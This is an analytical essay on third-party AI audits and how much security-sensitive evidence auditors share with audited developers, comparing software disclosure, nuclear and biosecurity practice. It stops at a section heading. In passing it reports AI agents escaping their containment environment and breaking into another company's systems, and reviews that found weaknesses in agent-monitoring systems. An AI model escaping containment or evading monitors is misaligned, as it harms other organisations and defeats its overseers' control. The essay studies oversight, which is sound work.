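# Security-sensitive findings in third-party audits of AI systems: what to withhold, and what the audited developer may see

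## What makes an audit finding sensitive, and who might see it

In a third-party AI audit, an outside organisation examines an AI company's models, systems or practices and reports whether the company's claims are true and whether its work meets a given standard. Auditors sometimes find material that could help someone do harm. For example, a model may explain a little-known step in making a weapon, or requests phrased a certain way may get past the refusals its developer trained into it. The auditor must then decide who receives which parts of the evidence. The audited developer is one possible recipient, because it needs some of the evidence to fix the fault or dispute the finding.

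### Audits, findings and rejections

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model or of the organisation running it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit, which can draw on both, is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party to assure others that stated information is accurate or that a company meets applicable standards. For example, testing a model with a set of virology questions is an evaluation, while the auditor's judgement that the company has its biological risks under control is an audit conclusion based partly on that test. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes the same distinction between an audit and the procedures it uses. These procedures,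 which contain most of the sensitive material, include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and uplift studies (experiments on how much a model helps people with a task).

A finding is an auditor's conclusion together with the evidence for it. A rejection is a verdict that a model or practice does not meet the standard, regardless of any legal or commercial effect. A finding is security-sensitive if its details could help someone cause harm or defeat a protection. The narrower term "misuse-relevant" covers findings about harm a person could do with the model, for example with biological or cyber knowledge. A finding that a server holding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is badly protected would be security-sensitive but not misuse-relevant.

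Private evaluators and government institutes do most of this work. Most of the private evaluators are small research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, or specialists such as SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. Consulting firms have begun to join them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Definitions of "third-party" vary. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves the term for independent researchers and calls evaluators under contract to the developer "second parties". Brundage and colleagues, however, count contracted auditors as third parties if they meet certain tests of independence.

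The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes in detail how developers use outside assessors. The Forum is an industry body of frontier AI companies, and the paper covers practices its members follow or are considering, not requirements. An assessor may confirm the developer's own work by re-running its tests, checking that they measure the right thing, or tracing the reasoning from results to a release decision. An assessor may instead use its own methods, including trying to break the safeguards as an attacker would. A specialist may also just supply knowledge the developer lacks.

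The Forum's advice on confidentiality mostly concerns what developers give assessors, which should be the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and model weights. The Forum says much less about the information assessors give developers. It expects assessors to make recommendations developers can act on, and it favours repeated rounds of feedback, which is natural when the developer has engaged the assessor. But it also notes in passing that outside help is especially useful in classified areas, because developers may lack the necessary data or expertise. An assessor working in those areas may hold evidence that it is not free to share with the developer.

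OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. This leaves the decision with the developer, so the word "rejection" fits the practice only loosely. After an adverse finding, the developer may fix the problem before release, as Brundage and colleagues report developers did after testing by the UK and US institutes. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer may also disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. An evaluator that has kept the right to publish can warn the public itself.

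The law requires very little of this. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations and that the EU's AI Act only recommended them. Illinois comes closer with SB 315, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute, though the quoted clause does not make a good result a condition of releasing a model. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, claims that the US government has a framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release, and that almost nobody knows what is in it. If he is right, a developer could be held to a standard without knowing what it is.

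It is hard to establish how often adverse findings lead to change. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, Belfer Center, November 2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and classified 211 findings as adverse results about identifiable models or developers. Of the 179 that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. The paper found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211, and binding action in one case. The 86% would include cases where a company repaired a safeguard but kept quiet about it for security reasons, so it should not be read as a rate of neglect.

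### Four kinds of sensitive content

The most familiar kind of sensitive finding is dangerous knowledge drawn from the model, such as a correct answer to a troubleshooting question about growing a pathogen, or a working attack on a piece of software. A leak endangers the public. The developer could get the same answer from its own model, but its staff may not have thought to ask, and they may be unable to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. The auditor's expert supplies that judgement, which is probably a large part of the hazard, because an attacker gains more from a page that a virologist has marked correct than from pages of unchecked output. Developers already treat such material as secret. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies explicitly withhold details of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

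A weakness in a safeguard is a way around a protection, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse) or a gap in the filter that screens the model's outputs. Disclosing the weakness endangers anyone whom a misuser could harm before the developer fixes it. Although the developer built the safeguard, it usually learns of the weakness from the auditor, and only the developer can repair it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could enable exploitation. Unlike dangerous knowledge, the details of a weakness lose much of their value to an attacker once a repair works, unless the same trick succeeds against other companies' models.

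Hidden test material is different because the auditor keeps it from the audited developer. A hidden test set consists of questions and answers held back so that nobody can train or tune the model on them. If they leak, later scores may rise without the model becoming safer, which harms future audits and the people who rely on them. The secrecy is incomplete because most evaluators reach a model through the developer's own interface, so the questions pass through the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to commit not to view, retain or train on the inputs and outputs without the auditor's explicit consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive markers that would later reveal whether a model had trained on the test. In biosecurity, they observe, the questions and answer keys may contain information that nobody should publish widely, so one document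 can be both hidden test material and dangerous knowledge.

Trade secrets, such as training methods and source code, can harm the developer if they leak. They affect what the public and rival companies may see, but they are no reason to withhold a finding from the developer, which already has them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) traces the problem to auditors' need for enough access to do their work, which a company that keeps its model weights private has reasons to limit. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval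 rights over the full text of reports.

Another of the agency's sources said that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. A company could therefore claim confidentiality to hide an embarrassing finding. Apollo Research's terms for its assessment at OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are meant to prevent this. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

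### The layers of a finding

An auditor can usually share part of a finding and withhold the rest. Suppose an auditor uses a hidden test set and rejects a model because it gives too much help with laboratory work on dangerous pathogens. That finding can be divided into six layers, listed here from least to most revealing.

| Layer | What it contains in this case | What the developer can do with it | What a leak could give away |
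|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The model fails on biological risk | Delay the release and ask for reasons | That the model may be worth misusing |
| Standard applied | The rule and the threshold for failing | Argue that the rule is wrong or does not apply | Where the bar lies, and so how to land just under it |
| Overall score | The share of questions the model answered correctly, with a margin of error | See how narrow the failure was | Roughly how capable the model is |
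| Method | Types of question, prompts, tools, settings and scoring rules | Spot a wrong model version or a faulty scoring rule | How to draw the same help out of the model |
| Item-level results | The outcome on each question | See whether one topic or a few odd items decided the result | Which dangerous topics the model handles well |
| Full transcripts | Every prompt and every answer | Check the grading line by line | The questions and the dangerous answers together |

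The order is only a rule of thumb. A jailbreak method may fit into one sentence, and anyone who has that sentence doesn't need the transcripts. The sensitivity of item-level results also depends on how they are presented. An auditor can list outcomes by question number and withhold the question text, which protects the test but prevents the developer from judging whether a question was fair.

The upper rows of the table give a developer little help in finding mistakes in a test. The Frontier Model Forum lists problems that re-running a test tends to reveal: errors in the original implementation, surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, biased scoring, and effects of settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. It also describes a subtler fault, in which a test of pathogen knowledge measures general microbiology rather than the ability to make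 a weapon. None of these problems would show in a verdict or an overall score. Evaluators who work in a hurry may well make such mistakes. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, according to NPR, while AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

### The possible audiences

Each layer can go to a different set of people. Within the developer, sharing with a few named staff, such as the engineers who maintain a safeguard and the executives responsible for it, is less risky than sharing with the whole workforce, where a leak is harder to trace and hidden questions might end up in training. A cleared representative is a vetted person who sees withheld evidence on behalf of a party that may not see it. A regulator may want the evidence to act on a rejection or to check the auditor. Other developers may have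 the same weakness in their models, but they are also competitors from whom a company guards its secrets. The public is the widest audience, and it includes attackers.

Existing proposals give different readers different versions of an audit report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and the company could publish a summary that the auditor attests is fair. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concerns private bodies that would check AI companies under an official overseer, also proposes giving the full report and record to the company and the overseer. Where an audit also covers a business that uses the developer's model, that business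 would learn how the model performs in its own setting but not the developer's trade secrets.

Both proposals include the developer's leadership among those who see everything. But Brundage and colleagues also want private evaluation sets to stay private from the company. Both recommendations can be followed only if the "full" report leaves out the test items. Brundage and colleagues do set a similar condition, which is that auditors should document their evidence and analysis where they can do so without compromising the integrity of the evaluation. When a finding rests on a hidden test, that condition may let auditors withhold much of what a developer would need to dispute it.

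In a materiality statement, an auditor tells the public whether redactions removed anything important to the conclusions. Apollo's terms allow it to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether major redactions were made. In some cases the auditor never receives the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property.

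Government evaluators have recognised the conflict between openness and security but have not resolved it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises talks held in San Diego in 2025 by a network of ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. The members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices so that others can replicate the results, and that they should check quality, for example by reading transcripts. What to share remained an open question, because openness about methods can also help people reproduce a concerning capability. The same conflict arises when a developer contests a rejection, because the method, the item-level results and the transcripts are the parts of an audit most likely to reveal an auditor's mistake, but they are often the most dangerous to share.

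People have proposed four main answers to this conflict. The first is that the auditor should show the audited developer everything. The second is that the auditor should withhold some findings, or parts of them, even from the developer. The third is a compromise between these two, in which the developer gets a gist, a summary of the secret evidence detailed enough for it to respond to, and a cleared representative examines the rest on its behalf. The fourth is that auditors should publish their findings unless someone can show that publication would cause a specific harm.

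## The case for showing the developer everything

On the first view, the auditor should give the audited developer a complete private report, with the evidence for every finding, and give everyone else a restricted version. Evaluators who work closely with AI companies already tend to do this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, is about evaluators who work in a developer's offices with employee-like access. It assumes that they will share their full findings with the relevant staff, and discusses only how much they should publish. The case for showing the developer everything is that the developer has to fix the problems, already has the model, and knows its own systems well enough to catch the auditor's mistakes.

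### Why the developer needs the details

Engineers can rarely repair a fault from a description of its effects alone. If an auditor reports that a filter fails but withholds the prompts that got past it, the engineers have to search for the gap themselves and may fix a different one. Software companies give each other more detail. When OpenAI finds a flaw in another company's software, its report typically includes the likely impact, the affected versions, and either steps to reproduce the flaw or a working demonstration of it, according to OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). An audited AI developer needs the same information. Detail can also speed up the repair. When METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, the company fixed one fault less than a day after METR identified it.

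A full report also adds little to the developer's power to do harm. The developer can run the model as often as it likes, and it may have versions without the usual refusals, which some companies have lent to evaluators. A thief would rather have the model than a report about it, so if a company can't keep the report safe, its model is probably at risk too. So if we trust the developer with the weights, we should also let it see the findings. This argument has some force, but a company can surround its model weights with special controls, while a report is a short document that people forward to colleagues. An expert's grading of the model's answers may also be new to the developer.

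The auditor may also be wrong, and often only the developer can show it. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a small example. Anthropic's comments on a draft led METR to clarify some wording and improve its methodology, though METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, so a developer that offers corrections may also be able to block publication.

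METR had a longer exchange with OpenAI when it worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits so they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. They asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and requested a more complete set of transcripts. An auditor that kept its draft findings from the company would have had trouble asking those questions.

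Auditors can also err by taking a flaw too lightly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in one of the company's products. The centre first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but on further analysis found that an attacker could use them despite those protections. If auditors passed on only the findings they considered serious, a developer might never hear about flaws like these.

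### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software security has a settled practice called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker first and the public later.

Someone who finds a vulnerability can report it to the maker directly or through an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards the report to the makers concerned as soon as practical and gives them the finder's name unless the finder objects.

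The maker then triages the report, working out whether it is right and how urgent it is. CERT/CC tells makers to check a report's accuracy when they receive it. The maker needs the details to do this, and the check can catch a mistaken finding before the public hears about it.

If the report proves valid, the maker writes a fix. CERT/CC will help to develop and test it, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. Where possible, CERT/CC and the maker also pass the fix privately to downstream companies that build the flawed component into their own products. One or two weeks before publication, CERT/CC typically sends its draft notice to the maker and the finder for comment.

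CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. The maker can negotiate over the date, but CERT/CC decides. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder, warns the downstream companies and publishes anyway. If the maker disputes the finding, CERT/CC also posts the maker's statement.

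According to CERT/CC, finders who see no responsible way to publish a flaw often publish it on their own to force the maker to act, so keeping a flaw quiet until someone has fixed it may not be safer.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives makers longer, with 90 days to fix a flaw before the team discloses it (Willis, 2025). If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. Since July 2025, the team has also published an early notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice lists the maker, the product, the date of the report and the 90-day deadline, but no technical details. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, updated on 3 November 2026, lists reports sent to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

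The early notice lets the public follow the disclosure timeline without learning how the flaw works. Willis concedes that it may bring some makers unwelcome attention, but he argues that the mere existence of a software flaw should not alarm anyone. This would be harder to argue for some AI findings. Even a bare notice that a named model is under review for the help it gives with pathogens would show a would-be attacker which model to try.

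AI companies that find flaws in other people's software have written their own disclosure policies. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws in open-source software, and in closed-source software that the company is authorised to examine. OpenAI keeps its first report private, usually publishes only with the maker's consent, and commits to no fixed timeline. But it reserves the right to publish without consent in several cases, including when the maker is unlikely to take appropriate action or has not been diligent after receiving the report.

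The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the argument that AI has undermined the 90-day disclosure window, and describes a much shorter embargo that also failed. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed with several Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared fixes together. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a fix ready, and Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within 24 hours. If other people are likely to find a weakness soon, keeping it secret gains little time, and the developer should have the full details at once.

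### Adapting the practice to AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors led by Shayne Longpre, proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI. As Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a finder would fill in a standard form that identifies the system, gives the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policies it violates. If the flaw lies in the model's outputs, the finder should add statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Software reports seldom need this, because the same steps usually reproduce a bug every time, while a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. An engineer who tried the prompt once might wrongly conclude that the report was false.

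The proposal also asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and to set up a reporting channel that lets people who find flaws discuss the repair anonymously. The proposal mainly concerns independent researchers. A contracted auditor already has a channel to the developer, but the contract may limit what the auditor can tell anyone else.

That limit matters when several developers have the same flaw. Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable" because similar systems are often susceptible to the same kinds of flaw. A finder who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and once that company announces a repair, attackers know what to try elsewhere. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and route them to everyone who could help with a repair, including model developers, hosting services, makers of apps built on the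 models, and government agencies. The public would hear after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the proposal as a reaction to how people reported flaws. They either emailed the developer and never heard about the flaw again, or shamed the company on social media. Longpre told the institute that neither reliably gets the problem fixed.

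When a flaw also affects other developers' models, showing the audited developer everything means showing those other developers much of it too. CERT/CC already notifies multiple software makers about shared flaws, often including some whose products turn out to be safe. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and AI developers are rivals who would like to know how each other's safeguards work, so the auditor has to split the report. Other developers need the prompts that defeated the safeguard so that they can test their own models. They don't need the first company's filter settings, and they may not need to know which company the auditor was working for.

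Repair is also less certain. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can "patch" a model at all. A developer may block the reported prompts but leave the underlying weakness in place, so that small variations still work. CERT/CC's rule of publishing after 45 days, with or without a fix, would then give the public a working method. CERT/CC's exception for repairs that require deep changes might cover such cases, but for a serious biological finding, setting any fixed date for releasing the full details seems too dangerous, however distant the date.

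### Security findings at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces this problem with weaknesses in plant security, which a saboteur could exploit during the months an operator may need to correct them. When its inspectors find one, the Commission gives the operator the full finding, because the operator employs the guards, maintains the barriers and alarms, and must correct the fault.

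Only some people inside the operator's company may read the details of a plant's defences and of any uncorrected weakness in them. These details count as Safeguards Information, which is unclassified but legally protected. Under the Commission's rule, section 73.22 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, anyone who wants to see them must normally need them for their work. They must also have passed a background check, including an FBI criminal-records check, that shows them to be trustworthy and reliable. The same tests apply to outsiders, including people who contest a licence in a hearing.

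The Commission releases the cover letters of its security inspection reports to the public but withholds the details of the findings. Correcting a weakness doesn't automatically make it public, because the rule requires officials to consider how disclosure would affect other plants with similar security systems, which may share the weakness just as AI systems may share a transferable flaw.

In this system, the full report goes to vetted individuals with a reason to read it, and the body that writes the report can order a repair. Most AI audits lack both features. The Commission doesn't need public pressure to make an operator act, so it can tell the public almost nothing. An AI evaluator working under a voluntary contract can't order repairs, and if it also gives up publication, it can do little except try to persuade the developer.

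### The pilot at OpenAI

A recent pilot in AI produced a full private report and a thin public one. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its own AI agents. The review was separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the terms. Each organisation sent one researcher. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. The researchers worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises.

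The evaluators found several weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose redactions independently, as had been allowed in some earlier evaluations. A reader therefore can't tell from the summary whether OpenAI removed anything important. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

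OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the repairs. They had also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise. The pilot is good evidence that a developer will accept detailed criticism of a sensitive internal system, and that evaluators can deliver it without the details becoming public. But the only public evidence that full disclosure leads to repair is OpenAI's own statement.

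*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* distinguishes four levels of public disclosure, which can be used to classify the pilot. The developer gets the full private findings at every level.

| Level | What the public learns | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, including whether a review took place | Exposes no weaknesses or trade secrets, so developers may agree more readily | Puts no outside pressure on the developer |
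| Statement that a review occurred | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Confirms that outsiders looked | Readers may take participation for a good result |
| Summary report | Also the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Leaves less material to check for secrets | Readers can't weigh the evidence |
| Detailed report | Also the methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions | Lets outsiders test the conclusions and other developers learn from them | Takes more work and risks exposing weaknesses |

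The OpenAI pilot produced a summary report, but the paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. Developers would have a limited time to point out factual errors and a narrow right to redact sensitive material. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, saying which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out.

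The paper also discusses an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would let them withhold the most important reports from the public. The paper's final recommendations favour the narrow redaction right instead.

### A willing and secure developer

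Coordinated disclosure works in software because the finder tells the maker everything and the maker knows that publication will follow on a date it does not control. Recent AI assessments have followed the first practice more closely than the second. Anthropic could veto METR's October review, and OpenAI could redact the pilot's summary. There are exceptions, such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published without needing approval from the four companies that had given it information. But a developer that receives everything and controls what others hear can do nothing about the findings, and I think this is the most serious weakness in the case for full private disclosure as companies now practise it.

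Piao and colleagues' study of 264 companies that build AI products offers some evidence of how willing such companies are to hear about flaws. It found that 96 of them (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws, only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies, and jailbreaks were rarely in scope. But the sample includes many small firms, and the companies with the clearest policies were typically the model providers, who are also the most likely to face an audit. The figures therefore describe the industry at large better than they describe OpenAI or Anthropic. The Belfer Center's low count of publicly documented responses is more direct evidence about the larger developers, though it leaves out flaws they fixed without saying so publicly.

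When publishing a finding would be too dangerous, another authority can press the developer to act on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators first take a serious finding to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar oversight body if the response is inadequate, and in exceptional cases to a government body, which would receive a largely unredacted report. This would bring AI closer to the nuclear arrangement. However, developers would have to agree to it, which is likely to be difficult while assessments remain voluntary, according to the paper. The evaluator would also need to know that the developer had failed to act, and it may not find out until its next visit.

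The developer must be able to keep the report secret, as well as willing to act on it. The Hugging Face break-in began when OpenAI's own models escaped the environment meant to contain them, and Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which its models reached other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents suggest that a report on weaknesses in monitoring should stay off any system the monitored agents can read and out of their successors' training data, though they don't show that either company would leak an audit report. A developer can also limit who reads the report. OpenAI, for example, uses a restricted mailing list for flaws in other companies' software. But courts can sometimes force disclosure, as when a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach.

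Even with a willing and secure developer, the case for showing everything is much stronger for some findings than for others. It is strongest for a safeguard flaw, because the developer needs the details to repair the flaw, and the repair makes those details less dangerous. The case is weaker for dangerous knowledge. To stop a model from helping with a step in making a weapon, engineers need to know which requests to block, but they may not need an expert to confirm the correct answer.

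A full report would also spoil a hidden test set. If the evidence is a state secret, the auditor may have no legal right to share it, however trustworthy the developer is. For example, a government tester might know from intelligence work which step stops most weapons programmes, and fail a model because it explains that step. The company's staff would learn from the full report which step it was.

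## The case for withholding some findings from the developer

Some auditors and regulators withhold part of their evidence from the company they examine, for three main reasons. A test stops measuring anything once the company has seen it, some evidence contains dangerous knowledge that the company lacks and may not lawfully hold, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Biosecurity evaluators and nuclear weapons experts already withhold evidence from AI developers for these reasons. Two older US regimes, for chemical plants and for banks, give some idea of the drawbacks of keeping a method secret.

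### Why an auditor might keep evidence back

An evaluator can't ask a model every possible question about growing pathogens, so it asks a few hundred and assumes the model would answer about the same share of the rest. That assumption fails once the developer has used those questions to adjust the model. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 dangerous questions, and the developer then trains it to refuse those 100. On the next audit, the score might fall to almost zero while the model still answers 70% of the dangerous questions that weren't on the test.

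This can happen without cheating. Engineers who know which items a model failed will naturally fix those failures, and a test stored on a company's systems can accidentally end up in training data. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but it makes it harder to follow Brundage and colleagues' recommendation to give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors.

When an audit tests a model for dangerous knowledge, the developer could learn some of that knowledge from an expert's judgement of the model's answers. If that judgement rests on classified work, company staff without a security clearance can't lawfully receive it. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* acknowledges that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes nuclear risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone.

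The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five readers and about 40% with fifty. The chances aren't really independent, since colleagues share the same email system and one intruder could reach all of them. But the benefit of extra readers usually shrinks, because the fiftieth engineer adds much less to a repair than the first, while adding roughly as much risk. On its own, this is a reason to limit the report to a few named people at the developer, but an auditor needs one of the other two grounds to justify withholding a finding from everyone there.

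### SecureBio's hidden tests

SecureBio publishes the rules for all its assessments of AI models. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation. It also runs other private tests for developers, but withholds the solutions and other scoring information. Developers receive summary statistics instead of item-level results, so that they can't pick out particular tasks and tune a model to them. SecureBio also forbids firms to train on any part of its tests.

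A firm could secretly break that last rule, which is one reason to have a holdout set. SecureBio regularly runs models on its holdout set and compares the results with those on its other tasks. If a model did much better on the other tasks, it had probably seen some of them in training. SecureBio also puts canary strings in its tests and checks whether tasks have leaked publicly. It says its procedures would withstand harmful misuse even if a firm violated its contract, but doesn't explain how. It reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation when the protections are inadequate.

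Under separate criteria, SecureBio redacts, anonymises, restricts or otherwise withholds "infohazardous" material, meaning information that could itself help someone do harm. To decide what qualifies, it checks whether the material is in the BioTIER refusal set (apparently a collection of biology content that models should refuse to provide), consults representatives from academia, civil society and governments, or does both. Outside advice is a useful check because an evaluator acting alone could use a claim of danger to hide weak evidence. But the published rules include no appeal for a developer that thinks SecureBio has withheld too much.

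The developer still gets more than a score. SecureBio sends it the report before publication so that it can identify confidential business information, and the report normally covers which tests SecureBio ran, with which tools and settings, and on which configuration of the model. A developer could use this to show that SecureBio had tested an early version or left out an important tool. It would struggle to show that a question was ambiguous or an answer key wrong, and AI test sets do have such faults. SecureBio publishes corrections when it discovers errors, but it has to find faulty questions and answers without much help from the developer, which has the most reason to look for them.

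SecureBio's rules seem reasonable for assessments that only advise. A developer that disagrees with a score can publish its own results and release the model anyway. If the score could block a release, a summary statistic would give the developer very little basis for contesting it. Sharing only overall scores also carries some risk, because a developer that receives enough of them can start to work out the answers to individual questions.

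### What nuclear weapons experts could tell Anthropic

In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether people could misuse Anthropic's Claude models, for example to develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the testers started with Claude 3 Sonnet and planned to continue with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Unlike in most evaluations, the government presumably kept the questions and expert judgements to itself.

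After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team, but the testers withheld their classified reasoning.

Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. The NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate a larger set of more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the classifier on the set and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts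 checked the labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were about weapons, because the 5.2% of weapons prompts that the classifier missed made up 3.8% of the whole set. In a set of around 300, only about 80 prompts would be harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag almost 4% of harmless prompts in general, which would be a serious nuisance in ordinary use, where harmless conversations are far more common than dangerous ones.

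The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic, flagging conversations about news from the Middle East that had nothing to do with building a weapon. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

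This is good evidence that a developer can build a useful defence from a filtered version of secret findings. In the earlier example, the tester knows from intelligence work which step stops most weapons programmes. An indicator list could cover the whole topic around that step, so the company would know to watch the topic but not which part of it mattered. This would cause more false alarms, because a broad list also catches more students and journalists.

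The NNSA's work with Anthropic is much weaker evidence about how a company could contest a rejection, because the NNSA was helping Anthropic improve a safeguard and there was no adverse verdict to dispute. Anthropic also treated the NNSA's labels as the correct answers. If the agency's experts had mistaken an ordinary textbook fact for a sensitive one, the classifier would have learned the mistake and scored just as high in the test.

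### Feedback from other government testers

When government testers find a weakness in a safeguard, they give the developer the details. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute attacked Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment. They found several kinds of weakness, including ways to get around a classifier completely, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its protections. OpenAI describes a similar exchange over two product flaws that the US centre found.

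Those accounts concern findings that the testers were free to share. Much less is public about classified tests. Neither government appears to have published a rule on what its testers must tell a developer afterwards, and the NNSA's indicators are the clearest public example of something a developer received from a classified test. Practice so far suggests that testers share weaknesses in safeguards fairly freely and rewrite or withhold the expert knowledge that makes an answer dangerous. But this is an inference from a few cases that developers chose to publicise, all of which ended well for them.

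A developer that failed a classified test therefore couldn't look up what it was entitled to see. This would matter most if the result affected whether the developer could release the model, as it might under the secret US evaluation framework that Marcus describes.

### Chemical plants and a hidden risk score

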